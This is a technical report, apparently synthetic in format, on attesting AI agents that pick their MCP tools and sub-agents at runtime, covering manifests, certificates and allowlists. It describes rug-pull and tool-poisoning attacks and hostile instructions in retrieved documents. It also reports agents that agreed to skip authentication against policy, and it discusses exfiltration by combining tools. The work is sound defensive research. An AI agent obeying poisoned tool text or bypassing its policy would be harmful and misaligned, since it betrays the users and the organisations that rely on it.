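# Attesting AI agents that choose their tools and sub-agents at runtime

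## What attestation proves, and what changes when an agent picks its components while running

In remote attestation, a machine sends a remote party signed evidence of the software and configuration it is running. The remote party compares this evidence with what it expected and decides whether to hand over data, release a key or act on a request. For example, a bank's server can refuse transactions from a machine in an unknown state, and a hospital's server can withhold patient records from one. Much of current practice covers routers, laptops and cloud servers, where someone can specify in advance what should be running.

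This kind of attestation is poorly suited to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls other software along the way, such as a tool that looks up prices, a second model that reads a contract, or a sub-agent that handles part of the job. Each of these is a component, meaning anything the agent can select that affects its behaviour. If the agent picks its components while it works, nobody can list them all at the start, so the usual comparison can't cover the ones added later.

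### One exchange, step by step

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state. The verifier checks the attester's evidence against expected values and reports the result. The relying party uses that result to decide whether to trust the attester with data or an action. An endorser, usually the hardware manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the attester's ability to sign honest evidence. A reference value provider, often the software's publisher, supplies the verifier with the measurements to accept. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

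Suppose a company's purchasing agent sends an order to a supplier, and the supplier's server wants evidence before it honours the order. The exchange can run like this:

1. The supplier's server asks its verifier for a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use, and passes it to the agent's machine as a challenge.
2. A protected part of that machine gathers measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a component, such as a program, a model file or a policy text: a short value that changes if a single byte of the component changes.
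3. The protected part signs the measurements and the nonce together, with a key that the rest of the machine cannot reach. The signed bundle is the evidence.
4. The supplier's server forwards the evidence, unread, to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with its reference values, which are the measurements it has instructions to accept.
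5. The verifier returns a result, either a plain pass or fail or a fuller set of claims. The supplier's server applies its own rules to that result and honours the order, refuses it or, say, accepts it up to a certain amount.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model. In their passport model, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to many relying parties. Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) want protocols to support both models, according to their working draft submitted to the IETF, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*. The background-check model gives the freshest results, while the passport model scales better and still works when the relying party cannot reach the verifier.

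Passing attestation proves something fairly narrow. In *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a 2024 IETF document about network equipment, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe the goal as letting an administrator know that software and configuration were "authentic and unmodified when the device started". Somebody had already judged whether the authentic version was any good when they supplied its reference value.

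The nonce proves that the machine signed the evidence after the challenge went out, but not that it took the measurements then. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values may have been measured at boot and stored since, and that the signer is responsible for making sure they still hold. Even if the measurements are perfect, the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. An operator can accept these limits for a router, whose software seldom changes, but for an agent, most of the difficulty comes from what can change between measuring and signing.

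### What the hardware measures, and when

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or a virtual equivalent, that stores and signs measurements that other software supplies. The chip holds a set of registers that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choosing. To extend a register with a measurement $m$, the chip replaces the old value $R$ with $H(R \,\|\, m)$, the hash of the old value followed by the new measurement. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order, and no later program can remove an earlier one.

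At boot, each stage hashes the next one and extends a register before starting it: the firmware measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the kernel, and so on upwards. The machine also keeps a readable log of what it measured. When a challenge arrives, the TPM signs the register values, and the verifier recomputes the chain from the log. If the two agree, nobody has altered the log, and the verifier can look up its entries one at a time among the reference values. (In one common command-line tool the nonce is an optional argument, according to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_quote(1)*, so a verifier has to insist on it.)

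A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to isolate memory and execution so that the host's operator cannot read or alter them, and it can sign evidence about its contents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the main designs. Intel SGX isolates selected parts of an application. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which makes it easier to run a complete agent inside them but increases the amount of software that everyone has to trust. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to GPU memory, which holds a model's weights during use.

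What a TEE measures at launch can be surprisingly little. On the virtual machines in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the AMD launch measurement covers the virtual firmware, the structure of a few special memory pages and the starting state of each virtual processor. It does not reach the operating system, let alone the agent. Google offers a virtual TPM for the rest, but software vouches for those measurements where AMD's security processor vouches for the launch. Across the technologies on Google's machines, the main registers divide up as follows:

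| Register | What it covers | When it gets its entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPM registers 0–7 | Firmware and its settings, boot loader, Secure Boot rules | During boot |
| TPM register 10 | Programs and files that Linux measures as it opens them | While the machine runs |
| AMD SEV-SNP launch measurement | Virtual firmware, starting state of the processors | Once, at launch |
| Intel TDX MRTD | Virtual firmware | Once, as the virtual machine comes into being |
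| Intel TDX RTMR 0–2 | Firmware settings, boot loader, kernel and its command line | During boot |
| Intel TDX RTMR 3 | Whatever software in the virtual machine records there | While the machine runs |

The hardware can record later events, because all four RTMRs can be extended at run time, according to the Linux kernel documentation. But software inside the machine has to write the entries. On Linux the usual candidate is the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a kernel feature that hashes programs and files before they load and keeps a log of them. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, it typically extends TPM register 10 with the log entries. Intel engineers adapted IMA to write to the TDX registers instead, because they found that TEE attestation focused on boot and launch and rarely covered anything afterwards.

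What IMA measures depends on its policy. The rules for the trusted computing base in the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* cover every program that the machine executes directly, the shared libraries it maps, kernel modules, and files that the root user opens for reading. If an agent downloads a new binary and runs it, IMA adds the binary's hash to the register. A tool written in Python can go unmeasured under these rules, since Linux may execute only the interpreter while an ordinary user's process reads the script as data. IMA on the agent's machine can't measure a tool that runs on somebody else's server, whatever the policy. Fedorkow and colleagues deferred the harder problem of continuously attesting what processes hold in memory, which they described as one that many researchers are still working on.

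### The agent's loop

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to discover and call tools offered by servers. One turn of the loop starts when the client, the part of the agent program that handles MCP communication, sends a server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool, which consists of a name, a schema for the arguments, and usually a description in ordinary language. The client puts these definitions into the model's context, the text the model takes as input for its next output. The model then writes a proposed call, with a tool's name and values for its arguments, but doesn't execute it. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code, and the result goes into the context for the next turn.

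In the Model Context Protocol specification, none of the standard fields in a tool definition holds a version number or a hash of the tool's code, so a server's operator can replace the code without changing the definition. The list of tools may also change. A server can notify its clients of a change so that they fetch the list again, but clients respond to the notification differently. *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user's report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes the same failure to respond in both Cursor and Claude Code. When a new tool reaches the model therefore depends on the client as well as the server.

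The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July removed the opening handshake and the protocol-level session. Each request is now self-contained, and any instance of a server can answer it. Two calls to the same tool, a second apart, may run on different machines, so evidence about the machine that answered one does not establish what answered the other. Servers also set a lifetime for their tool lists, during which a client can keep using a stored copy.

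At launch, the agent's machine holds the firmware, the kernel, the agent program, its starting prompt, the addresses of some tool servers and perhaps a model file. Tool definitions arrive with the first request. The code that answers a tool call often runs on other machines. A remote model can change version between calls. Sub-agents do not exist until the agent starts them, and it may write their instructions when it does. Forough and colleagues accordingly describe one TEE that can enclose the agent's core, its local memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool use, with external tools and storage outside it or only partly covered.

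The same division appears in agents' credentials. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the identity of a model (its weights) from that of an agent (its prompt, tool grants and other settings, all of which can change) and that of a workload (the running process). They write that standard workload credentials authenticate "the container and not the content".

### Why the old measurement still passes

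Suppose the purchasing agent's virtual machine starts at 9:00, and the registers record the firmware, the kernel and the agent program. At 9:20, a logistics server that the agent already uses adds a tool for rebooking freight. The client fetches the new list, and the tool's description enters the model's context as a few hundred bytes of text in the memory of a process that was already running. No boot stage ran and Linux loaded no new program, so nothing extended a register. At 9:30, the supplier sends a fresh nonce. The machine signs the same register values as at 9:00, and the verifier finds that they all match.

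The program in memory is exactly the one on the verifier's list, and it is working as intended when it fetches tools that did not exist at nine o'clock. Similarly, a web browser's hash identifies the browser but not the pages it will load.

Mihalcea and colleagues argue that evidence from the start of a connection cannot cover the connection's whole life, and they want fresh evidence before payments and similar actions. But requesting evidence more often does not by itself reveal a new tool. Unless something has first measured the tool and extended the registers, the fresh signature covers the same measurements as before.

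### The purchasing agent and its supplier

In the invented example used throughout this report, the purchasing agent can choose among several models and 40 tools. Each tool has 3 live versions because its operator rolls out updates gradually. A typical task uses 6 of the tools, makes 30 calls and starts 2 sub-agents, perhaps one to compare freight quotes and one to read contract terms. The agent then sends its order, and the supplier's server, the relying party, must decide whether to honour it.

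How much the verifier can help the supplier depends on what anyone knew about the agent's components beforehand. The easiest case is when the operator knows every component and fixes the set before the agent starts. The operator can then write a manifest, which lists the permitted components with a hash or other identifier for each, and have the machine measure it at launch. A certificate can also tie the agent's identity to the manifest. If the agent cannot use anything outside the manifest, a verifier can treat it much like an ordinary server.

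The purchasing agent as described is harder. Its operator knows every component it might use, but cannot say which 6 tools a given task will need. Measuring all 120 tool versions in advance is quite feasible, and so is a verifier with 120 reference values. A single expected hash for the whole selection is not. Choosing 6 tools out of 40, and one of 3 versions of each, allows

$$\binom{40}{6} \times 3^6 \approx 2.8 \text{ billion}$$

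selections, before anyone counts the models or the order in which a register records the entries. The verifier has to check components one by one. And a list of what the agent could have used does not reveal what it did use.

If an agent can discover new tool servers while running, there may be no reference value for a tool when the agent finds it. The evidence can still include the tool's hash if something on the tool's side measures it. The verifier can confirm that the hash is genuine but has no reference value to compare it with. It can then refuse the component or apply a rule about something else, such as who signed it. The same problem can occur when the buying company has fixed and documented the set of components, if the supplier's verifier never received the reference values.

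The supplier, for its part, would like answers to these questions:

- Does the order come from the buyer's own agent, running unmodified on genuine hardware?
- Which models and tools, in which versions, contributed to the order?
- Could the agent have used something that its owner never approved, and what would have stopped it?
- Did the two sub-agents run under the same limits?
- Do the answers hold at the moment of the order, or only at launch?

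Attestation can't show whether the order is sensible. Forough and colleagues warn that a hostile instruction in a retrieved document can redirect the agent's tool calls. Every component may still match its reference value while that happens.

Engineers can respond to the missing list in four ways, which they can combine. They can fix the set of components by closing the manifest before the session starts and measuring it along with the agent. They can keep an allowlist of reference values, or of rules for acceptable measurements, which the verifier uses to recognise whatever component the agent picks. They can attest per call, by obtaining or checking evidence about each component at the time of a call and binding that evidence to the call. Or they can attest the policy, by measuring both the rules for which components the agent may call and the program outside the model that applies those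 rules to every call. The supplier then learns the limits on the agent's choices even where it never sees the choices.

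## Fixing the permitted tools and models before the session starts

An operator who knows every tool and model an agent might use can write them all into a manifest, hash it, and give the verifier that one hash to check. The hash covers the whole list, so it stays the same whichever tools and models the agent picks, and nobody has to predict which 6 tools the purchasing agent will need for a particular order.

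The procedure goes like this:

1. List the components. For the purchasing agent, that means 120 tool versions, several models and the sub-agents it may start.
2. Decide which bytes to hash for each component.
3. Put the list in canonical form, meaning one agreed sequence of bytes for the same content.
4. Bind the hash of the list to something the verifier already checks, which can be the machine's launch measurement or the agent's credential.
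5. Refuse access whenever the list that the agent is running with has a different hash.

In the first step, the purchasing agent's manifest should list all 3 live versions of each tool as permitted. An easy mistake is to list only the version each tool is running that morning. The 40 tools could then yield $3^{40}$ different lists, about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, and the hash would become outdated with the next gradual update.

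Canonical form matters because a hash depends on bytes, and programs write the same content in different bytes. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a proposal for adding signatures to MCP, gives the example of the number 1.0, which Node.js writes as `1` and Python as `1.0`. A manifest that passes through both gets two hashes. Sharif's remedy is RFC 8785, a standard that sorts the keys in a JSON document, removes spare whitespace and allows only one way of writing each number. It leaves the order of items in a list alone, so the operator must also sort the tools. (Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) revision of 28 July, servers should return their tools in a deterministic order, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) the list no longer varies from one connection to the next. Both changes help.)

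Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared stored hashes of tool-server descriptions with freshly computed ones and wrongly marked 34 of 781 as out of date, because the program that stored the hashes had stripped whitespace first and the check had not. A verifier with the same bug would reject honest agents.

For the fourth step, the hardware's launch measurement may not cover the manifest. If it doesn't, a measured launcher has to read the manifest, extend a register with its hash (such as RTMR 3 on Intel TDX or a TPM register), and only then start the agent. The verifier then finds the manifest's hash in the evidence alongside the agent program's hash.

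Alternatively, an issuer that the verifier trusts can put the hash in a signed credential together with the agent's public key. This needs no special hardware, but it shows only what the issuer approved, and the machine may be running something else. An issuer can prevent that mismatch by signing only for keys that an attested TEE holds. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations, uses a separate signed credential for each tool, which the tool's provider issues to one named agent. Another agent cannot copy it and pass it off as its own. These credentials show that the agent has certain tools but don't rule out others, so they can't replace a hash over the complete list.

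The refusal in the last step should not depend on the model's cooperation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, against their stated policy. The experimenters attributed this to the language model treating the policy as negotiable. Ordinary code should therefore make the comparison, both in the relying party's server, which withholds the data or the key, and in a gate, the program that intercepts the agent's calls.

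### What to hash for each tool

An operator can hash a tool's name, its description, its input schema or its implementation, meaning the code that runs when the agent calls it. Each hash catches different changes:

| What the hash covers | Changes it catches | Changes that get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | A renamed tool | Everything else, including another tool under the same name |
| Description | Any edit to the text, including new instructions aimed at the model | New arguments, new code |
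| Input schema | New, missing or retyped arguments, and edits to any text inside the schema | A reworded description, new code |
| Implementation | Any edit to the hashed code | New behaviour in libraries, data or services outside the hash |

An operator will normally want all four. Sharif hashes the name, description and input schema together, with an optional field for the web address of the tool's author. Sharif argues that a hash of the schema alone would miss the most common form of tool poisoning, in which an attacker writes instructions for the model into the description.

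A description can also be wrong from the start. In a survey of 2,214 MCP servers, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 9.93% of tools had a description that did not match their code, and 35% of servers had at least one such tool. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. If an operator approves one of these tools based on its description, the hash check will pass even though the description is wrong.

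To hash the implementation, the operator needs the code of the tool's dependencies as well as its own source files. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, found three tools that answered differently after a reinstall, although every version number was the same. The software kit the tools relied on accepted two major versions of a validation library, and the newer one worded its error messages differently. A hash of the tools' source code would not have changed, but a hash of all the installed files, or of the container image, would have.

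Models divide the same way. If the model runs on the operator's own machine, the manifest can hold a hash of its weights and of any adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies the model). If the operator reaches the model through a provider's interface, the operator has only the provider's name and a version label.

### When a tool changes after approval

A rug pull is a malicious change to a tool after the user has approved it. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with first describing the attack. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that asks for permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks after the user agrees, the provider changes the code on its server so that the tool searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads the files. The tool is still labelled "v1.0", so the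 user isn't asked to approve it again.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways an attacker can tamper with a tool: swapping its description, redirecting its address to another server, adding a backdoor behind the same interface, and compromising a library that its code depends on. A hash of the definition catches the swapped description. If the manifest also records the server's address, the gate can catch a simple redirection. The hash doesn't catch the backdoor or the compromised library, because neither changes the definition.

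*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that MCP does not require a client to ask the user for fresh approval when a tool definition changes, even if the client has fetched the new tool list and can detect the change.

Bhatt and colleagues want providers to sign each tool definition, including its version number and the permissions it needs. The client checks the signature and looks up what the user previously approved. If the version number is new, the client requests approval again. If the version is the same but the content's hash has changed, the client logs tampering and requests approval again. Sharif's client also stores the last hash for each tool on each server, and if the hash changes it can alert the user, reject the tool or accept the change. But it accepts whatever hash it sees first. A manifest avoids this weakness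 because the operator reviews and hashes the definition before the agent connects.

Neither scheme can detect new code on a remote server. The client hashes only the text of the definition, so the hash stays the same when only the server's code changes. A signature adds only evidence that a particular provider wrote the text.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the signed definition should also include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. This catches a changed interface, but their own wallpaper tool would still pass if its provider kept the old definition and contract, because it could upload the documents while taking the same requests and returning the same responses. They also require a new signed version for any change in functionality, but that rule relies on the provider to follow it, and in a rug pull the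 attacker is the provider or someone who has broken into its server.

Tools can change while their labels stay the same, usually for ordinary reasons. Chen and colleagues recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 published servers, then repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers without a change in version number. Three were weather tools with new content, and three were the tools with the new validation library. The seventh, which recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, drifted until its answers differed from the originals by the maximum the scale allowed. They found no evidence of malice in any of the seven, but a hash of the tool definitions would have been the same if the changes had been malicious.

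For a remote tool, the operator can either run a copy of the code inside the agent's own measured machine and hash it there, or get the tool's server to attest itself. If the operator does neither, the manifest entry is only the provider's promise about its own code, and the operator should label it that way for the verifier.

### Zhou's capability-bound certificates

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, turns the procedure into a complete certificate system based on a separation between capabilities and context. A language model processes both tool definitions and user messages as tokens, but the program that runs the agent uses them differently. The tool definitions, the model and the permissions determine which real-world actions the agent can take, and they seldom change. The conversation and the user's instructions change constantly and affect which of those actions it takes.

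Zhou argues that existing identity and authorisation systems treat a new tool like a new message and leave the agent's credentials unchanged. In one example, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its certificate stays valid. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation.

The proposed certificate becomes useless when the capabilities change and is indifferent to the context. It extends X.509, the format that websites use for their certificates. It holds the agent's identity and public key, the identity of whoever issued it, the model's provider, name and version, the tool manifest, limits on access and delegation, a statement of how reproducible the agent's outputs are, and the dates of validity. For an agent $v$ with $n$ tools, the manifest hash is

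$$H_v^{\text{cert}} = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}(\{(sid_i,\, ver_i,\, h_i,\, P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n})\big)$$

where $sid_i$ is a tool's identifier, $ver_i$ its version, $h_i$ a hash of the tool and $P_i$ its permissions. At any time $t$ during the run, the same calculation on the current tool list $S_v(t)$ gives

$$H_v(t) = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}(S_v(t))\big)$$

and the agent gets access only if $H_v(t) = H_v^{\text{cert}}$. A new memory or user preference has no effect on either hash. A new tool breaks the equality, and the agent has no access until a person or organisation with the authority to do so issues a new certificate.

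For an open-source tool, $h_i$ is a hash of the source code. For a closed-source tool, it is a hash of the public descriptor, which Zhou defines as the name, version and API schema. Zhou acknowledges that a provider could change the implementation without changing the descriptor, and proposes to catch this by replaying recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. The descriptor also omits the tool's description unless the schema contains it, so an operator who follows Zhou should add it. The manifest hash does not cover the model. The certificate binds the model by provider, name and version, so new weights under an old version label would not invalidate the certificate.

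When the agent requests a credential, for instance a key to the supplier's ordering system, the verifier goes through four phases:

1. **Chain integrity.** The chain of certificates must start from an issuer that the verifier trusts, each signature must be valid, and no certificate may grant looser limits than the one above it.
2. **Capability binding.** The verifier hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
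3. **Trust constraints.** The credential's risk tier must fall within what the certificate allows.
4. **Revocation.** The issuer must not have withdrawn the certificate.

A failure at any phase ends the request, with a specific reason.

Remote attestation can repair a weakness in the second phase. The verifier receives the current tool list as an input, and in one version of the protocol the agent calculates the runtime hash itself, so a compromised agent program could load a new tool and keep presenting the old list. Zhou correctly writes that a TEE alone does not solve the problem of tools acquired at run time, since the old launch measurement still passes. The certificate alone is also insufficient, because the supplier needs evidence that the code reporting the tool list is the code somebody reviewed. The gate that compiles the list should therefore be part of what the machine measures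 at launch.

The basic design also makes the agent show its whole manifest. This does no harm within one company, but the purchasing agent's tools might reveal to a supplier which competitors the buyer asks for quotes. Zhou's enhanced version uses BBS+ signatures, which sign a list of separate attributes. The agent can reveal some attributes and use a zero-knowledge proof to prove statements about the rest without disclosing their values. The buyer could prove that a trusted issuer signed the certificate, that the model is one of an agreed set, and that the runtime hash matches the hidden manifest hash. The supplier would then know that nobody had changed the manifest, but it couldn't see which tools were listed, so it would have to rely on the issuer's judgement of them.

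Zhou timed both versions on an Apple M2 computer. Basic verification takes about 97 microseconds, nearly all of it spent on the signatures in the certificate chain, at roughly 33 microseconds each. Hashing a manifest takes 5 microseconds for 10 tools and 52 for 100. With selective disclosure, the agent takes 14.7 milliseconds to generate a proof. The verifier takes 13.8 milliseconds to check it, about 142 times as long as basic verification. If the purchasing agent were checked at each of its 30 calls, the basic version would add about 3 milliseconds to the task and the selective disclosure version about 0.85 seconds. Computing time is not much of an objection to either version, since Zhou puts a typical MCP call at 50 to 500 milliseconds.

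### Measuring the whole skill set at session start

Kurtz and Krawiecka propose "skill-level attestation" in their Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a framework for managing the identities of software agents in companies. It applies to agents whose functions, APIs and plugins are all fixed at startup and stay constant for the session. The machine would include the full set of tools in the TEE's initial measurement. One signed report would then cover the agent program, the model's weights and the tools, with no need for a system that admits new tools later. They describe the idea as speculative and offer it mainly to make the requirement precise.

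By their account, the scheme would guarantee that nobody had tampered with the measured tools since a signing authority signed them, and that the agent had no other tools during the session. It would not guarantee that the tools suit the task, or that the signed code was free of vulnerabilities and logic errors. The scheme's value therefore depends on how carefully the signing authority examines each tool before signing it.

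Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe a "composition problem", in which an agent might smuggle data out by combining tools that are harmless individually. The purchasing agent could do this with two tools it needs, one that reads contracts and another that sends messages to suppliers. They suggest scoring the risk of combinations separately.

Their first guarantee is weaker for the APIs in the set, because a TEE can't measure code that runs on a remote server. It can measure at most the service's address, its definition and the local code that makes the call, so neither this measurement nor a certificate would detect a rug pull on the server. The second guarantee holds only if the measured agent program refuses to load anything else. A verifier would have to review the program to establish that, because the hash only identifies it.

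### Token formats for stating a model and its capabilities

A verifier from another company has to find the model and the manifest in the evidence, so the two sides need a common format. The IETF's general format is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed set of claims about a device or software. EAT became RFC 9711 in 2025, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists it as a Proposed Standard. It has no AI-specific claims, but two authors have proposed some.

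The more concrete proposal, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), defines claims for a hash of the model's weights and architecture, an identifier for the training data, a hash of the policy on inputs, the agent's capabilities and the API addresses it may call. Tokens can nest, so an agent with several models gets a sub-token for each one, with its own hash and, if necessary, its own signer. If one sub-token fails, the verifier rejects the whole token unless its policy allows otherwise. For a proprietary model in the cloud, the token should include an identifier that the verifier can match against a statement from the provider.

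The capability lists in Huang (2025), *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, are more abstract, with entries such as "web_access" and "code_exec". The table also includes Sharif's proposal, which uses its own credential for agents instead of an EAT.

| Draft | Date and stated expiry | How it states the model | How it states tools and capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
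| Messous | February 2026, expiry 27 August 2026 | Identifier, hash of weights and architecture | Text labels, list of permitted API addresses |
| Huang | June 2025, expiry December 2025 | Hash or identifier | Text labels, policy constraints |
| Sharif | March 2026, expiry 14 September 2026 | No field for it | Text labels, and a signed hash for each tool definition |

All three are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit without the IETF's endorsement. Drafts last at most six months, and all three of these versions have expired. An implementer can use the claims, but another company's verifier may not support them.

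None of the three has a claim for the hash of a complete tool manifest. Messous mentions tools and prompts as possible later additions. The supplier can learn from a permitted API address where the agent may send requests, but not what code answers them, and "code_exec" could describe almost any agent. For now, two companies that want to exchange manifest hashes have to agree on a claim of their own.

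### When a fixed list is enough, and what it costs

The method works well for an agent with a modest set of tools that its operator can inspect and run locally. For example, a company might run an agent that matches invoices to orders, with eight tools and one model, all inside its own TEE. The manifest can hold hashes of the code and weights, and a verifier with one reference value for the manifest learns everything the agent could have used. If half of the tools run on other companies' servers, the manifest is still useful, but it fixes only the definitions of those tools.

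Some tools make even an accurate list uninformative. Zhou separates bounded tools, such as a file reader, from unbounded ones, such as a shell or a code interpreter. An agent whose manifest correctly lists a shell can use it to do nearly anything, including downloading and running a program that does the same thing as an unapproved tool. An operator who relies on a manifest has to leave unbounded tools out, sandbox them or monitor them while they run.

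The main drawback is that somebody has to approve a new list after every legitimate addition or update, because each one changes the hash. Zhou estimates that 10 tools with weekly updates need about 520 certificate operations a year, at under 100 microseconds each. That is negligible computing time, but Zhou's first requirement is that a person or an organisation explicitly re-authorises every change, and a person needs far longer to review an update. At the same rate, the purchasing agent's 40 tools would need 2,080 approvals a year, or 8 every working day. The actual rate will vary, but *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 54.6% of the tools in its sample of MCP servers had changed or disappeared by the latest version.

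Zhou suggests reducing the work with certificates that renew automatically and wildcard versions, such as any release of a search tool from 2.0 up to but not including 3.0. Both help, but wildcards weaken the protection. An entry that accepts future releases cannot contain a hash of their code, so a malicious version 2.4 would also pass.

Under this method, an agent that discovers a new tool cannot use it until somebody has reviewed the tool and issued a new manifest. When the logistics server adds its freight-rebooking tool at 9:20, the tool is not on the manifest. If the gate filters out unlisted definitions before they reach the model, the agent carries on with its old tools but cannot rebook freight. Without that filter, Zhou's rule cuts off all the agent's access, even to unchanged tools, because the list as a whole no longer matches. If the old manifest's hash is part of the launch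 measurement, whoever issues the new manifest also has to restart the agent.

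## Building a list of acceptable measurements

A manifest works when one operator can fix the list of components in advance and share it. If a supplier's verifier doesn't receive the buyer's manifest, or the supplier wants to judge the components itself, the verifier needs its own allowlist. The agent can pick any 6 of its 40 tools, and the verifier looks up whatever components appear in the evidence on that allowlist.

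Somebody first has to fill the list of acceptable measurements. For the purchasing agent, it has to cover components the supplier didn't write: 120 tool versions, several models, the agent program, the gate, and the firmware and kernel underneath them.

### What an entry contains

A hash is enough for a lookup, but the verifier's rules also have to refer to versions and platforms, and the people who maintain the list have to know what each hash belongs to. An entry for a freight-quote tool that runs in its own TEE might look like this:

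| Field | Example | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | Freight-quote tool, with its publisher's name | Tells the verifier which entries apply |
| Version | 2.3.1 | Lets a rule set a minimum |
| Platform | AMD SEV-SNP | The same software has a different launch measurement on Intel TDX |
| Firmware level | 8 or higher | Excludes machines whose firmware has known flaws |
| Measurement | A SHA-384 hash | The value to compare with the evidence |

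The platform and firmware fields matter when the measurement covers a whole virtual machine. If the agent's own machine hashes the tool's files, the other three fields are enough. Keylime is an open-source verifier for Linux machines with TPMs, and its *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* documents an even simpler format that lists the accepted hashes for each file path. If a measured file isn't listed, Keylime marks the whole machine as failed.

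Companies that exchange entries need a common format. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, the IETF's candidate format for reference values and endorsements. An entry identifies one "environment", for example by vendor and model, and gives its expected version, hashes and security version number. The security version number typically rises only when a release fixes a security flaw, so a publisher can declare a minimum safe level without listing every release. The creator of a CoRIM file signs it, and other parties can sign the same content, so a verifier could require signatures from both a tool's publisher and an outside auditor.

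As a shorthand, one CoRIM entry can hold several registers with several acceptable hashes each, and the verifier then accepts every combination of them. If a publisher used this to list three versions for each of six tools, the verifier would accept all $3^6 = 729$ combinations, including any that nobody had tested. Writing a separate entry for each tool version is safer. To express a condition across several components, the publisher needs a conditional endorsement, another kind of entry that adds a claim only if every listed component matches.

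CoRIM is still a draft, intended to become a Proposed Standard RFC. Version 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in last call, the working group's final round of comments. The open-source verifier project Veraison has implemented the format, but the draft lists that code as alpha and written for version 6. CoRIM's fields are generic, so two companies that want to describe tools and models would have to agree on a profile, and a verifier that doesn't recognise the profile must reject the whole file.

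### Where the values come from

The most independent way to get a value is for the verifier, or someone working for it, to build the component from its source code and hash the result. If the hash matches the published one, the distributed program corresponds to the source. This requires a reproducible build, which produces identical bytes on every machine, and many builds don't. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists the usual causes: compilers embed timestamps, parallel steps finish in varying order, and linkers record file paths. One component that does any of this, anywhere in the build chain, is enough to change the hash. A supplier with 40 tools from many publishers should expect to reproduce some of them at most.

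The publisher can also calculate the values and sign them. Tinfoil, which hosts AI models in TEEs, pins hashes of its firmware, virtual machine image and model weights in a public repository. The weights need their own hash because they load after boot, too late for the processor's launch measurement to include them. Tinfoil then records the measurements of each release in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The log makes it hard for the company to secretly give one customer a different value, but it can't show that a release does what the company claims.

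*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each MCP server publish an attestation document at a fixed web address. Public servers don't do this today, so the host program relies on a locally signed manifest instead. The reference value then comes from the agent's side, and a supplier who accepts it is trusting the buyer. The proposal also forbids hosts from treating a server's admission as permission to use all its tools, so the allowlist still needs an entry for each tool.

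A verifier can import a signed list from a third party, such as an auditor. This suits a small supplier that can't examine 120 tool versions. However, anyone who corrupts the list affects every verifier that imports it.

Keylime provides a script that generates the list from a working machine. If an attacker has already changed a file on that machine, the script will record the changed file as acceptable. Keylime recommends creating the list in a secure environment, ideally on an encrypted computer that never connects to the internet.

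If the purchasing agent and a contract-reading tool run in separate TEEs and must attest each other before sharing anything, the developer can't simply put each one's hash in the other's code. Adding the tool's hash to the agent's code changes the agent's hash. Adding that new hash to the tool's code then changes the tool's hash, so the copy in the agent is out of date. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) solves this by giving each program the data to reconstruct the other's source code, from which it derives the expected hash at runtime. In a prototype with two Amazon enclaves, deriving the hash by rebuilding the other enclave's image took about 100 times as long as hashing its source code. Most operators would find it simpler to keep the list of acceptable measurements outside both programs and sign it.

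### Kettle: getting a value from a build inside a TEE

If a tool's build is not reproducible, the publisher can run the build inside a TEE and provide evidence of what went in and what came out. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable builds*, presented a general design for this. Their prototype added 42 seconds of start-up time and 14% to the duration of a build. Kettle is a later open-source system of the same kind, and a build with it goes as follows:

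1. The developer fixes every dependency to a version and a hash, then requests a build of one particular commit (a saved state of the source code) with a fresh nonce.
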